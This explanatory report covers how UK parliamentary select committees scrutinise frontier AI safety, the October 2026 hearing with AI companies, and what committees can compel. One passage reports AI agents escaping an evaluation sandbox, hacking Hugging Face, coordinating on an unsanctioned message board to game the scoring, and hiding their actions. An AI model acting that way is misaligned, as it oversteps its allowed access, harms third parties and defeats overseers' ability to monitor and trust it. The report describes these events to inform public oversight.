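# How UK parliamentary committees question AI companies and government about frontier AI safety, and what they can compel

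## Select committees and the UK's approach to frontier AI

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs, peers or both that the UK Parliament appoints to examine a government department or a subject and report on it. In recent years, several have examined the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They question companies, former employees, academics, ministers and officials, normally in public (oral evidence), and they collect and publish submissions (written evidence). A committee's investigation of one subject, called an inquiry, usually ends in a report with recommendations, and by convention the government replies within two months. On 13 October 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the BIST Committee) took oral evidence from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It published its report five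 weeks later, and on 30 November the Prime Minister took questions about AI from a committee made up of other committees' chairs.

A select committee cannot make law, fine a company or stop it releasing a model. It can question people in public who might prefer not to answer, and it has a long-standing power to send for persons, papers and records, though this power is weaker in practice than it sounds.

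### Who sits on a committee, and what it may examine

The BIST Committee has eleven members: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Ministers do not sit on the committee. The parties divide the seats roughly in proportion to how many MPs they have in the Commons. Each party's MPs elect their committee members by secret ballot, and the House then confirms them.

After a general election, the parties divide the committee chairs among themselves, again by strength, and the whole House then elects each chair by secret ballot from MPs of the party allotted that post. Some candidates stand unopposed; UK Parliament's *Results of Select Committee Chair elections* gives the figures for contested elections since 2020. The Commons adopted these elections in 2010. Before that, the whips, who manage each party's MPs, had a large say in who sat on committees, including those meant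 to scrutinise their own ministers. A Labour chair such as Liam Byrne, who leads the BIST Committee, now owes the post to MPs of all parties, which makes it easier for him to press a Labour government.

In the House of Lords, a selection committee proposes committee members and chairs, and the House appoints them. Most Lords committees cover themes, while most Commons committees cover government departments.

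That link to departments comes from Standing Order No. 152, one of the permanent rules of the House of Commons. The order, as published by UK Parliament, provides for committees to examine the "expenditure, administration and policy" of the main government departments and their associated public bodies, and lists which committee covers which department. The rule dates from June 1979, and the early texts in UK Parliament's *Select committees related to government departments* set up twelve committees of nine to eleven members each. Science shared a committee with education and the arts.

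A departmental committee's remit follows its department's, so it covers AI only to the extent that the department does. When a prime minister reorganises the departments, the Commons has to reorganise its committees to match. According to the Liaison Committee's *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026), the chairs of the Commons committees are also re-examining the committees' "core tasks", a list their predecessors first agreed in 2002, with Byrne leading the work.

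Three other bodies are easy to confuse with a select committee. A public bill committee is a temporary group of MPs who go through one bill clause by clause, vote on amendments and then disband. An all-party parliamentary group is an informal association of MPs and peers with a shared interest, and it has no official standing and no power to summon witnesses. A statutory public inquiry is an investigation that a minister sets up under the Inquiries Act 2005, usually into a disaster or failure. Its chair can compel evidence, and people who refuse to provide it can be prosecuted.

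### Why Parliament needs outside evidence

MPs examining hospitals or railways can visit them, read the regulator's files and call the officials who run them, but they have much less access of this kind when they examine frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that most of the companies building the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its head office is in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is American.

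Much of what affects safety happens inside the companies before the public sees a product, which adds to the difficulty of distance. This includes how a model behaved in testing, how well its safeguards held and what the company's own staff use it for. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on an OpenAI model escaped the company's test environment in July 2026. They reached the internet, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took steps to hide what they had done. The agents were part of an internal evaluation and were not on sale in Britain.

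Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the incident on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and what grounds the government had for confidence in the developers' own safety tests. She had to ask because no public register of such incidents existed.

The same problem is more acute when companies use AI to build AI. At a hearing on 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read out part of a letter from the government's AI testers (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The testers wrote that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, but that how far it would go was highly uncertain. The people best placed to reduce that uncertainty work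 for the companies. At the same hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If he is right, even an evaluator to whom a company gives access may not be free to tell Parliament everything it found.

### The AI Security Institute

The government can engage with frontier AI through the AI Safety Institute, which Rishi Sunak's government founded in 2023. Rough describes it as the first state-sponsored organisation to work on advanced AI safety in the public interest. It became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, told Onwurah in a letter that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications (Kyle, 2025). His examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyber-attacks, and commit crimes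 such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. They test models before and after release for potentially dangerous capabilities and for how well their safeguards work, and they suggest fixes to the company. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (Narayan, 2026), that by late April 2026 they had tested over 30 models from developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He added that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment.

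Parliament is poorly placed to check that. Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to its Gemini 3 model, and in January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. In his answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan declined to say, explaining that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models AISI can see because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can. This secrecy may be reasonable in return for the companies' cooperation, but it means MPs know roughly how many models AISI has tested without knowing which ones it has missed.

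Companies give AISI access to their models voluntarily. No law obliges them to hand over a model before release, or at all, so the government has to negotiate for access. In his statement to the Commons on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the minister reported weeks of work with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before their release. The talks ran from a gathering of developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. They seem to have worked, since AISI was by then evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, among other new models.

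AISI is a research body inside government, not a regulator, and it cannot block a release. If its testers conclude that a model is too dangerous to publish and the developer disagrees, AISI can argue its case and warn ministers, but it cannot order the company to withhold the model. The BIST Committee said that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that AISI will hear of incidents.

### No statute on frontier AI

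The UK has no statute on frontier AI safety. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July. Rough reports that no such legislation had followed by mid-October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by then.

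Data protection and equality law already apply to organisations that use AI, as do the rules of particular sectors such as medicine and finance. The government's stated view, which Narayan repeated in his April answer, is that for nearly all AI systems the rules should apply where an organisation puts the system to use. Under this approach, regulators focus much more on the hospital that relies on a diagnostic tool than on the laboratory that trained the underlying model. That has some merit, since the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. But it fits frontier AI badly when the danger arises before anyone has put the model to use, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

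The government's position has shifted somewhat. In his October statement, Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the Lords, to deal better with AI-enabled attacks and loss of control over AI systems. One idea was a way to identify and report near misses. The bill is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, so even a stronger version would not obviously regulate how companies develop frontier models. In a speech at Imperial College London the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary", which does not specify where legislation is needed.

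### Who answers for AI after the 2026 reorganisation

Until July 2026 the answer was fairly simple. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created in 2023, held AI policy and housed AISI, and one Commons committee shadowed it. Burnham became Prime Minister that month and abolished the department. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, and the minister's official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, between them show where the pieces went:

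- The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI.
- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), an enlarged business department, took AI policy, data infrastructure, semiconductors and the adoption of AI across the economy, along with science.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took telecoms and the Government Digital Service, and brings together the government's work on online safety.

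Narayan has been Minister for Artificial Intelligence since 20 July, jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST, and he attends Cabinet. A new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister. Outsiders cannot easily tell how "AI strategy" in one department differs from "AI policy" in the other.

AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, as the government's page *AI Security Institute* correctly states. At the end of November 2026, however, the footer of AISI's own website still described it as part of DSIT, a department that no longer existed. The footer appears even under *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the letter that Burnham read from.

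In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop criticised the break-up of DSIT, arguing that the department could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital services. The new minister's responsibilities are split and he has no united department behind him, but he has a seat at the Cabinet table, and AISI now sits close to the Prime Minister. For select committees, Dunlop's worry about coordination seems to outweigh those advantages, because the split also divided the work of scrutiny.

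The Commons had to change its select committees to match the reorganised government departments. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported on the eve of the vote that the Business and Trade Committee would become the BIST Committee, and that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee would become the Science and Technology Committee, with an official remit covering only the Government Office for Science. Both changes went through. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) announced a hearing on DSIT's abolition for 15 September under the old name, and the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists the transcripts under the new one.

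This formally left AISI outside the remits of the two committees that have followed it most closely, because the Cabinet Office ordinarily answers to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee. In practice, committees interpret their remits broadly, and the BIST Committee gave AISI a central place in its November report. It also helps that Narayan is a minister in the department the BIST Committee shadows.

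### The committees that have examined AI safety

Frontier AI has also come up in committees that do not shadow a government department. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has up to six members from each House, held ten oral evidence sessions and received over 70 written submissions in the inquiry that led to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). MPs can attend another committee's hearings as guests, as Onwurah did when Narayan gave evidence in February 2026 (transcript, Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Unlike the other committees, the Liaison Committee questions the Prime Minister across the whole of government, so AI gets only a share of its time.

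| Committee | Remit | Chair | Work on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIST Committee (Commons) | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and its public bodies | Liam Byrne | Long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance: company hearing 13 October 2026, first report 18 November 2026, continuing |
| Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (Commons), now Science and Technology Committee | DSIT until 2026; now the Government Office for Science | Greg Clark until 2024; Dame Chi Onwurah since | Governance of AI, October 2022 to May 2024; letter to the AI minister and hearing on DSIT's abolition, September 2026 |
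| Joint Committee on Human Rights (both Houses) | Human rights in the UK, excluding individual cases | Alex Sobel at the time of the report; Lord Alton of Liverpool chaired the February 2026 hearing | Human rights and the regulation of AI, July 2025 to September 2026 |
| Communications and Digital Committee (Lords) | Media, digital and the creative industries | Baroness Stowell of Beeston at the time of the inquiry | Large language models and generative AI, July 2023 to February 2024 |
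| Liaison Committee (Commons) | Work of the select committees; evidence from the Prime Minister | Dame Meg Hillier, chosen in 2024 | No separate inquiry; questioned the Prime Minister on AI, 30 November 2026 |

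## How a hearing is set up and run: the session of 13 October 2026

The BIST Committee's hearing of 13 October 2026 took up one afternoon in Portcullis House, the MPs' office building opposite the Palace of Westminster. MPs heard three panels, an hour apart: researchers, some of whom had left AI companies over safety; policy executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta; and the director of AISI with two senior civil servants. The committee organised the session quickly, in about four weeks, by skipping some of the usual steps.

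### What prompted the hearing

The break-in at Hugging Face in July had already put AI safety on Parliament's agenda. Onwurah wrote in a House of Commons letter of 4 September that OpenAI's agents had got past the limits of a cybersecurity evaluation by communicating through "an unsanctioned message board". METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it appears, to learn how the evaluation was scored. Onwurah asked the AI minister whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack, or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

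Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI labs of gambling with people's lives, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's complaint also covered Anthropic's competitors. Hubinger's agreement makes the resignation harder for Anthropic to dismiss as the act of one unhappy employee, because he heads the relevant research team and still works there.

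Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation and his plan for a hearing on trust and AI security. Within a week he had also invited the companies, citing "the warnings of industry leaders and whistleblowers in recent weeks" as evidence that British policy was not ready. The committee's published questions do not mention Hugging Face, although one, on circumvented safeguards and failing human control, comes close to describing the break-in there. The break-in therefore looks more like the background to the hearing than its immediate cause, though it had made the September warnings much harder to dismiss.

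### The invitations and the questions

On 22 September the committee published its letters to the four companies, with a list of questions that MPs might ask. The list, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), covered three subjects:

- **Testing.** Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or should the law require testing before release?
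- **Incidents.** Do companies accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents? The committee's examples were deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication (a model making copies of itself without permission) and evidence that human control may be failing.
- **Competition.** What prevents rivalry between companies, or between countries, from producing a race to the bottom in safety, and which international requirements should be mandatory?

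According to *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026), a report in the business newspaper City AM, MPs would also ask what would force a company to halt development of a powerful model and whether regulators should be able to block a release.

Most of these questions are about what the law ought to be. Only the one about halting development concerns a company's own conduct, and none covers how many serious incidents it has had or which models it has kept from AISI. A company can therefore answer most of the list without disclosing anything. The incident question is the most useful of the three published ones, because a company can answer it with a yes or a no, and MPs can later quote a yes back to it as a commitment. Publishing the list three weeks ahead gave the companies time to rehearse, but it also meant that witnesses had no excuse for needing to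 go and check.

Koopman writes that Byrne "has invited" the companies, which matches the committee's own wording, but her headline incorrectly describes them as "summoned". A summons is a formal order, and the committee had not issued one. Any of the four could have declined without defying Parliament, though being the only one absent would have looked bad. Senior executives of all four testified, according to *AI giants face UK parliament over safety and regulation* (Smith, 2026), a television report for the broadcaster CNA.

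The minister replied to Byrne's letter on 23 September, welcoming the planned hearing and saying that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and instead enclosed an article he had published in the Times. The committee therefore knew three weeks before the hearing that ministers had not ruled out or announced any intervention.

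### How the committee chose and ordered its witnesses

A committee normally announces an inquiry, invites anyone to submit written evidence, and uses the submissions to decide whom to hear in person. Its staff, led by a clerk, suggest witnesses and approach them, but the members choose. They usually want a mix of experts, people with direct experience, and people responsible for the decisions under examination.

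The BIST Committee took these steps out of order. It first presented the session as part of its existing work on the UK's economic strategy for AI, but by the day of the hearing had made it the first session of a separate inquiry. The committee issued no general call for written evidence beforehand, which let MPs question the companies while the September warnings were fresh. But it also meant MPs had no written answers from the companies to a common set of questions, which would have let them spend the hour on whatever the companies had left out.

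The programme, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), was as follows.

| Start | Witness | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2pm | Daniel Kokotajlo | Executive director, AI Futures Project |
| | Aengus Lynch | AI researcher |
| | Steven Adler | Co-founder and chief scientist, Guidelight AI Standards |
| | Geoffrey Irving | Co-founder and chief scientist, Resolution |
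| 3pm | Lord Booth-Smith | Policy head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Anthropic |
| | Tom Duff Gordon | Vice-president in charge of policy for the same region, OpenAI |
| | Owen Larter | Senior director, Google DeepMind |
| | Rob Sherman | Vice-president, global policy, Meta |
| 4pm | Henry de Zoete | Director, AISI |
| | Cat Little | Permanent secretary, Cabinet Office |
| | Alexandra Jones | Director general for science, innovation and growth, BIST |

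Coxon, whose departure from a frontier company was the most recent and most talked-about, was not on the first panel. *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) had reported in mid-September that he had an invitation to give evidence to Parliament.

The committee met in private at 1.15pm, 45 minutes before the public session. Committees commonly use this time to go through the staff's briefing and decide which member will lead on each subject.

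The order of the panels let MPs question later witnesses about earlier evidence. Former insiders spoke first, and MPs put their evidence to the companies straight afterwards, so the companies had to respond to particular allegations from named people who knew the business. AISI and the officials came last, so MPs could ask them about everything said in the previous two hours. Putting the government last also prevents ministers or officials from saying they need to hear the industry's views first. This is a familiar pattern, and in July the same committee, under its old name, finished an earlier inquiry with three ministers, one of them Narayan (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

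This arrangement made the session less fair and less accurate. The first panel had left the table by the time the companies answered, so it could not point out evasions or mistakes. The panel was also one-sided. All four members are known for work on AI safety, and none for arguing that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks, a view that many competent researchers hold. This left the companies to make the case, although they had the most obvious interest of any witnesses in making it.

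### What the former employees said

Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, described the industry's tolerance of risk as "catastrophically high" and said that companies are building ever more powerful models without knowing how to control them (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He told MPs that he had left because he came to believe OpenAI would not act responsibly as it pursued superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at virtually every task.

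He also said he had felt pressure at OpenAI to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler, who worked there until late 2024, described resistance within OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous", and told MPs that whether it is dangerous "does not depend on whether you call it dangerous".

These claims deserve different amounts of trust. Kokotajlo and Adler are first-hand witnesses to the pressure they felt. The claim about unpublished research is more valuable to a committee because it is possible to check whether there are documents that OpenAI decided not to release, and an OpenAI executive was due to appear before the same committee within the hour. "Catastrophically high" is an informed judgement about how much risk companies are willing to run, not a measurement, and a listener could accept every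 fact in Kokotajlo's evidence and still dispute it.

The only number to come out of the panel was a second-hand estimate. A former OpenAI researcher told MPs that an Anthropic employee, whom Koopman does not name, put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at five per cent. The figure is that employee's estimate, not the witness's own or Anthropic's official one. It is also the chance of AI plotting, not of AI succeeding, so quoting it as a five per cent chance of human extinction changes its meaning. In a court, much of the argument would be about whether to admit such second-hand evidence. A select committee has no such rule, so MPs can give it whatever weight they like.

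Both men's inside knowledge was also about two years old, and Adler acknowledged that OpenAI's culture may have changed since he left. Neither worked there when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they could help MPs understand how such a company makes decisions, but not how OpenAI made its decisions in that case. Current employees could explain that, but they take a much larger risk by speaking. A later section describes the legal protection available to them.

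### Who the companies sent

Byrne had addressed his letters to Duff Gordon at OpenAI; Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland; Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice-president at Google DeepMind; and Derya Matras, Meta's vice-president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Koopman reported that he asked them to confirm by 29 September that "an appropriate representative" would attend. Of the four, only Duff Gordon came, and the other three companies sent someone else. Google DeepMind's change was substantial, because Kavukcuoglu is a machine-learning researcher and Larter works on policy.

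The committee did not ask for the chief executives, so they did not refuse to come. It wrote to a policy chief, two regional heads and one technical leader. It let each company decide who was appropriate, and all four chose policy staff.

There is a reasonable case for sending policy executives. They know the law, can state the company's position on a proposed rule, and will deal with the government afterwards. Most of the committee's questions were about proposed rules, and a safety researcher might not have had the authority to say whether the company would accept mandatory incident reporting.

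But policy staff do not run the tests or decide whether to release a model. They can pass on only what colleagues have told them about how a safeguard failed or how close a model came to the company's own limit. They are also practised at answering politicians. Booth-Smith was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street and is a member of the House of Lords, so a Commons committee could not have ordered him to attend. In her September letter, Onwurah had already objected to another Anthropic appointment, that of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, to what she called a "global lobbying role". She saw a clear conflict of interest because he meant to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. The frankest public statement about Anthropic's readiness that autumn came from Hubinger, a researcher, replying to a colleague who had resigned. MPs would probably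 have learned more from an hour with him than from an hour with all four policy chiefs, but his frankness would also make a company hesitate to send him.

### The company panel

MPs put the first panel's evidence to the companies and asked how they work with AISI. The next day, Byrne said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that he had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe".

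The committee's announcement attributes no answer on testing, incident reporting or competition to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta individually, and it includes no reply from any of them to Byrne's criticism. On its own, "disarray" supports only the conclusion that the four companies did not present a common view of what the rules should be. It does not show that all of them resisted regulation. If anything, it suggests that not all of them did, since four companies that all rejected binding rules would have sounded united.

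This disagreement matters most for the question about competition. A company that would accept mandatory testing may still be unwilling to test more slowly than its rivals voluntarily, because it alone would be at a disadvantage. A rule that binds every company removes that problem, which is the usual argument for having one. A voluntary agreement could in principle do the same, but only if the companies agreed on its terms. According to Byrne, they were far from agreeing, which is a stronger argument for legislation than anything a single company could have said.

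### AISI and the officials

With AISI on the last panel, MPs could ask the companies at three o'clock how they had cooperated with its testers, then ask the testers the same question at four. This is a useful way to check the companies' answers, but AISI is not entirely free to speak, because it sees models only with the companies' consent. A director who publicly accused a company of holding back, even correctly, might find it harder to get access to that company's next model.

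The clearest result of the hearing came from the two civil servants. Byrne reported an "admission from senior officials" that the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". Narayan had already left the matter open in his September letter and his statement of 12 October, but by keeping every option under consideration he gave the impression that a decision was in progress. The officials' admission showed Parliament how far that decision had got.

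No minister was on the panel. Civil servants can explain the government's policy but do not make it, so once Little and Jones had confirmed that there was no decision, MPs could learn little more by asking them what it should be. Officials are also limited in what they may disclose, as a later section explains.

### What an hour of questions can establish

The four companies share an hour, so each has 15 minutes, including the time MPs spend asking questions. If MPs put the three published questions and City AM's two further ones to every company, they will have three minutes for each of the 20 answers and no time for follow-ups or the first panel's allegations. If seven members attend, as they did in July, each will have less than nine minutes with the whole panel.

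Transcripts number the questions, so committees can be roughly compared by how many they ask. Byrne's committee asked the three ministers 43 questions in July. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked ten when it questioned Sherman and a Microsoft executive in February 2026. Short questions make it harder for a witness to wander off the subject, and long ones leave room for explanation, but a witness with a prepared position can handle either.

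MPs also do the questioning themselves. A barrister in a public inquiry may spend a whole morning taking one witness through the documents, closing off each possible answer in turn. Committee members take turns, usually by subject, so an unsatisfactory answer may go unchallenged because it is somebody else's turn. Parliament can permit barristers to examine witnesses instead, as it did for the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a joint committee that investigated the banks in 2012 and 2013. Such arrangements are rare, and they work best when the committee already has the documents.

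The lack of documents seems to be the more serious limitation. MPs rely on a brief from a small staff, published material and what earlier witnesses have told them, while the companies know what is in their own test results. A skilled questioner can expose a contradiction between two things on the record, but can't uncover an incident that nobody outside the company has heard of. Former employees help a little by telling MPs what to ask about, which may be the best reason to hear them first.

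An earlier hearing with two of the October witnesses showed how easily witnesses can avoid a direct question in this format. During the Lords communications committee's inquiry into large language models in 2023–24, Baroness Stowell asked Sherman, for Meta, and Larter, then at Microsoft, whether they could recall a model that somebody had identified as unsafe. PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* reported that they "dodged the question almost entirely", in a session where "many words were said and not a lot of actual information conveyed". A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. Meta had been publishing its weights, so a direct answer would have been awkward for the company.

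A hearing can put a company's position on the record, let people compare rivals' answers to the same question, and make evasion visible. The two executives failed to answer a peer's question in public and on camera, and a computer games magazine reported it. Nobody outside the industry would have noticed if they had failed to answer a letter. To get facts that only the company has, a committee needs documents, or independent testers with a right to see the model.

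The chair also heavily influences what the public learns in the first days. Byrne's verdict of "disarray" appeared the morning after the hearing, when the committee was still promising a transcript "shortly", so anyone who wanted to check it against the evidence had to watch the recording. Committees usually publish an uncorrected transcript first. Witnesses can then ask for errors to be corrected, but can't rewrite what they said, and by then the news coverage is over. As chair, Byrne speaks with some authority about what the committee heard, but his comment was his own, and the committee did not agree a text until its report in November.

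### An inquiry without an end date

On 14 October the committee announced that the hearing had opened a long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance. It cited whistleblower testimony, resignations by safety experts and warnings from the highest levels of national and international security as its reasons. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, had given one such warning on the day of the hearing, when he described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

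The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee plans to keep this inquiry open as individual pieces of work finish. Most inquiries end with a report, after which the committee moves on to another subject and the government's reply may get little attention. In this one, the committee plans to use evidence sessions on particular points, correspondence, visits, engagement with people affected and short reports, timed to reach government, regulators or industry before a decision. It will issue narrow calls for written evidence with specific questions, instead of one general call. Alongside its November report, it issued a call on the UK's part in securing a global convention on AI safety during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

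Its first test case is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The committee intends to compare the protections the government has proposed for the bill with the evidence it hears, including on how companies test for safety and report incidents. It has also undertaken to track commitments and return to unanswered questions. This addresses the main weakness of a one-hour panel, which is that a witness can run down the clock until the next member's turn. The committee may then ask the same question again by letter.

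The plan suits a subject in which a model can be out of date before the government replies to a report on it. It is a lot of work, though, for eleven MPs who also have to scrutinise the rest of the business department. Every tool on the committee's list depends on the companies' cooperation, since the list includes letters and visits but no orders to attend or hand over documents.

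## What a committee can order, and what happens to someone who refuses

The House of Commons has delegated to the BIST Committee the power to send for persons, papers and records, so the committee can order someone to attend, answer questions or hand over documents. If the person refuses, only the House can punish them, and since 1880 it has given non-members nothing worse than a reprimand.

### Who holds the power, and whom it covers

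The wording of the power is centuries old. On 6 February 1667 the Commons set up a committee on a bill about estates that depended on the lives of missing people, and gave it power "to send for Persons, Papers, and Records" (*House of Commons Journal Volume 8*, British History Online). Committees still have this power only because the House delegates it to them.

Departmental committees can compel any witness within the UK except the Crown and members of either House, according to White's *In contempt?*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government. The Crown includes ministers, so the Liaison Committee can ask the Prime Minister to attend but can't order him to. Committees also can't order officers of government departments to produce documents, according to the House of Commons Information Office's *Disciplinary and Penal Powers of the House* (2010).

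A committee can summon almost anyone it might want to hear from about frontier AI, including chief executives, safety researchers, former employees and outside evaluators, provided they are in the UK. Arguing that AI safety is another committee's business would not excuse a company. Mark Hutton, then Clerk of the Journals and an editor of Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, said in the Committee of Privileges' *Select Committees and Contempts* (2019) that committees have always interpreted their own remits.

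The exemption for peers is awkward when a peer works for a company, as Lord Booth-Smith does for Anthropic. MPs and peers discussed this in the Committee of Privileges' *Select Committees and Contempts* (2021), after Sir Bernard Jenkin complained that a BBC chairman who sat in the Lords had refused to appear before a Commons committee. Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, said he wouldn't support an arrangement in which a peer could decline to attend but his managing director could not. He thought a committee should be able to call a peer who holds an outside post to appear in that role.

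Lords committees have had the power to summon witnesses only since 2008, when the House of Lords gave it to them largely to bring them into line with Commons committees. Christopher Johnson, a Lords clerk, told the Committee of Privileges in November 2021 that none of them had yet issued a summons. He said that when a witness was reluctant, hinting at an unspecified sanction had been enough.

The legal basis is also more scattered in the Lords. Gordon and Street (2012), in *Select Committees and Coercive Powers*, traced it to standing orders, a procedural handbook and the motion that creates each committee. They concluded that a joint committee, such as the Joint Committee on Human Rights, can probably use a power only if both Houses have granted that power, though neither House's standing orders make this clear.

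### From invitation to penalty

A committee that meets a refusal can take the matter through seven stages, and the process can stop at any of them.

| Stage | Who decides | What can stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The committee | The person can decline, since an invitation carries no legal duty |
| Summons | The committee, which agrees an order for its chair to sign | Committee members may not agree, or the person may be exempt or abroad |
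| Report to the House | The committee | The committee may prefer not to advertise that a witness has defied it |
| Order by the House | All MPs, if the Speaker allows the motion priority | The Speaker may refuse priority, or a government majority may vote the motion down |
| Referral to the Committee of Privileges | All MPs, again with the Speaker's agreement | A government majority, or a debate that runs out of time |
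| Finding of contempt | The House, on the advice of the Committee of Privileges | A general election, or a decision to wait for related court cases |
| Penalty | The House | It has no usable penalty beyond admonishment, a formal reprimand |

Nearly all witnesses accept a committee's invitation. John Benger, then Clerk of the House, told the Committee of Privileges in July 2019 that about 3,000 people give evidence in each parliamentary session. Committees issued one summons between 1992 and 2007, and 11 or 12 after that. He thought committees had become more assertive since the House began electing their chairs, and that reluctant witnesses had gone from being confused to being openly defiant.

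A summons names a date and time. The committee sends it by registered post, or the Serjeant at Arms, the officer responsible for order in the Commons, has someone deliver it by hand. Benger disliked how much this resembled court procedure. He thought a summons really meant "we will publish a criticism of you" if the witness stayed away, and that committees should say so openly.

If the witness ignores the summons, the committee can report this to the House, which may or may not act. White writes that committees have tended to avoid reporting possible contempts because doing so could expose their powerlessness. Threatening to report someone is therefore often more useful to a committee than actually doing it.

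The decision then passes to people who have not followed the inquiry. The Speaker decides whether a motion about the refusal should take priority over other business. The Leader of the House, a government minister, traditionally moves the motion, though other MPs can. If the Speaker allows it, the government can't prevent a debate but can still win the vote.

In April 2026, the Commons voted on a Conservative proposal for the Committee of Privileges to investigate whether Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, had misled the House about appointing Peter Mandelson as ambassador to the United States. In Hansard's *Referral of Prime Minister to Committee of Privileges* (2026), the Speaker reminded MPs that they were deciding only whether to refer the matter, not whether anyone had committed a contempt. He also warned that if they had not voted to close the debate by 7pm, the House would have to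 return to it another day. MPs rejected the referral by 335 votes to 223 after Labour MPs received orders to oppose it, according to AAP's *MPs vote against probe of UK PM's Mandelson statements*.

A government has much less reason to protect an outside witness than its own leader. But ministers may want something from an AI company, such as early access for AISI to its next model, and a vote to censure one of its executives could then be inconvenient. No government has yet had to decide whether to support a censure vote in that situation.

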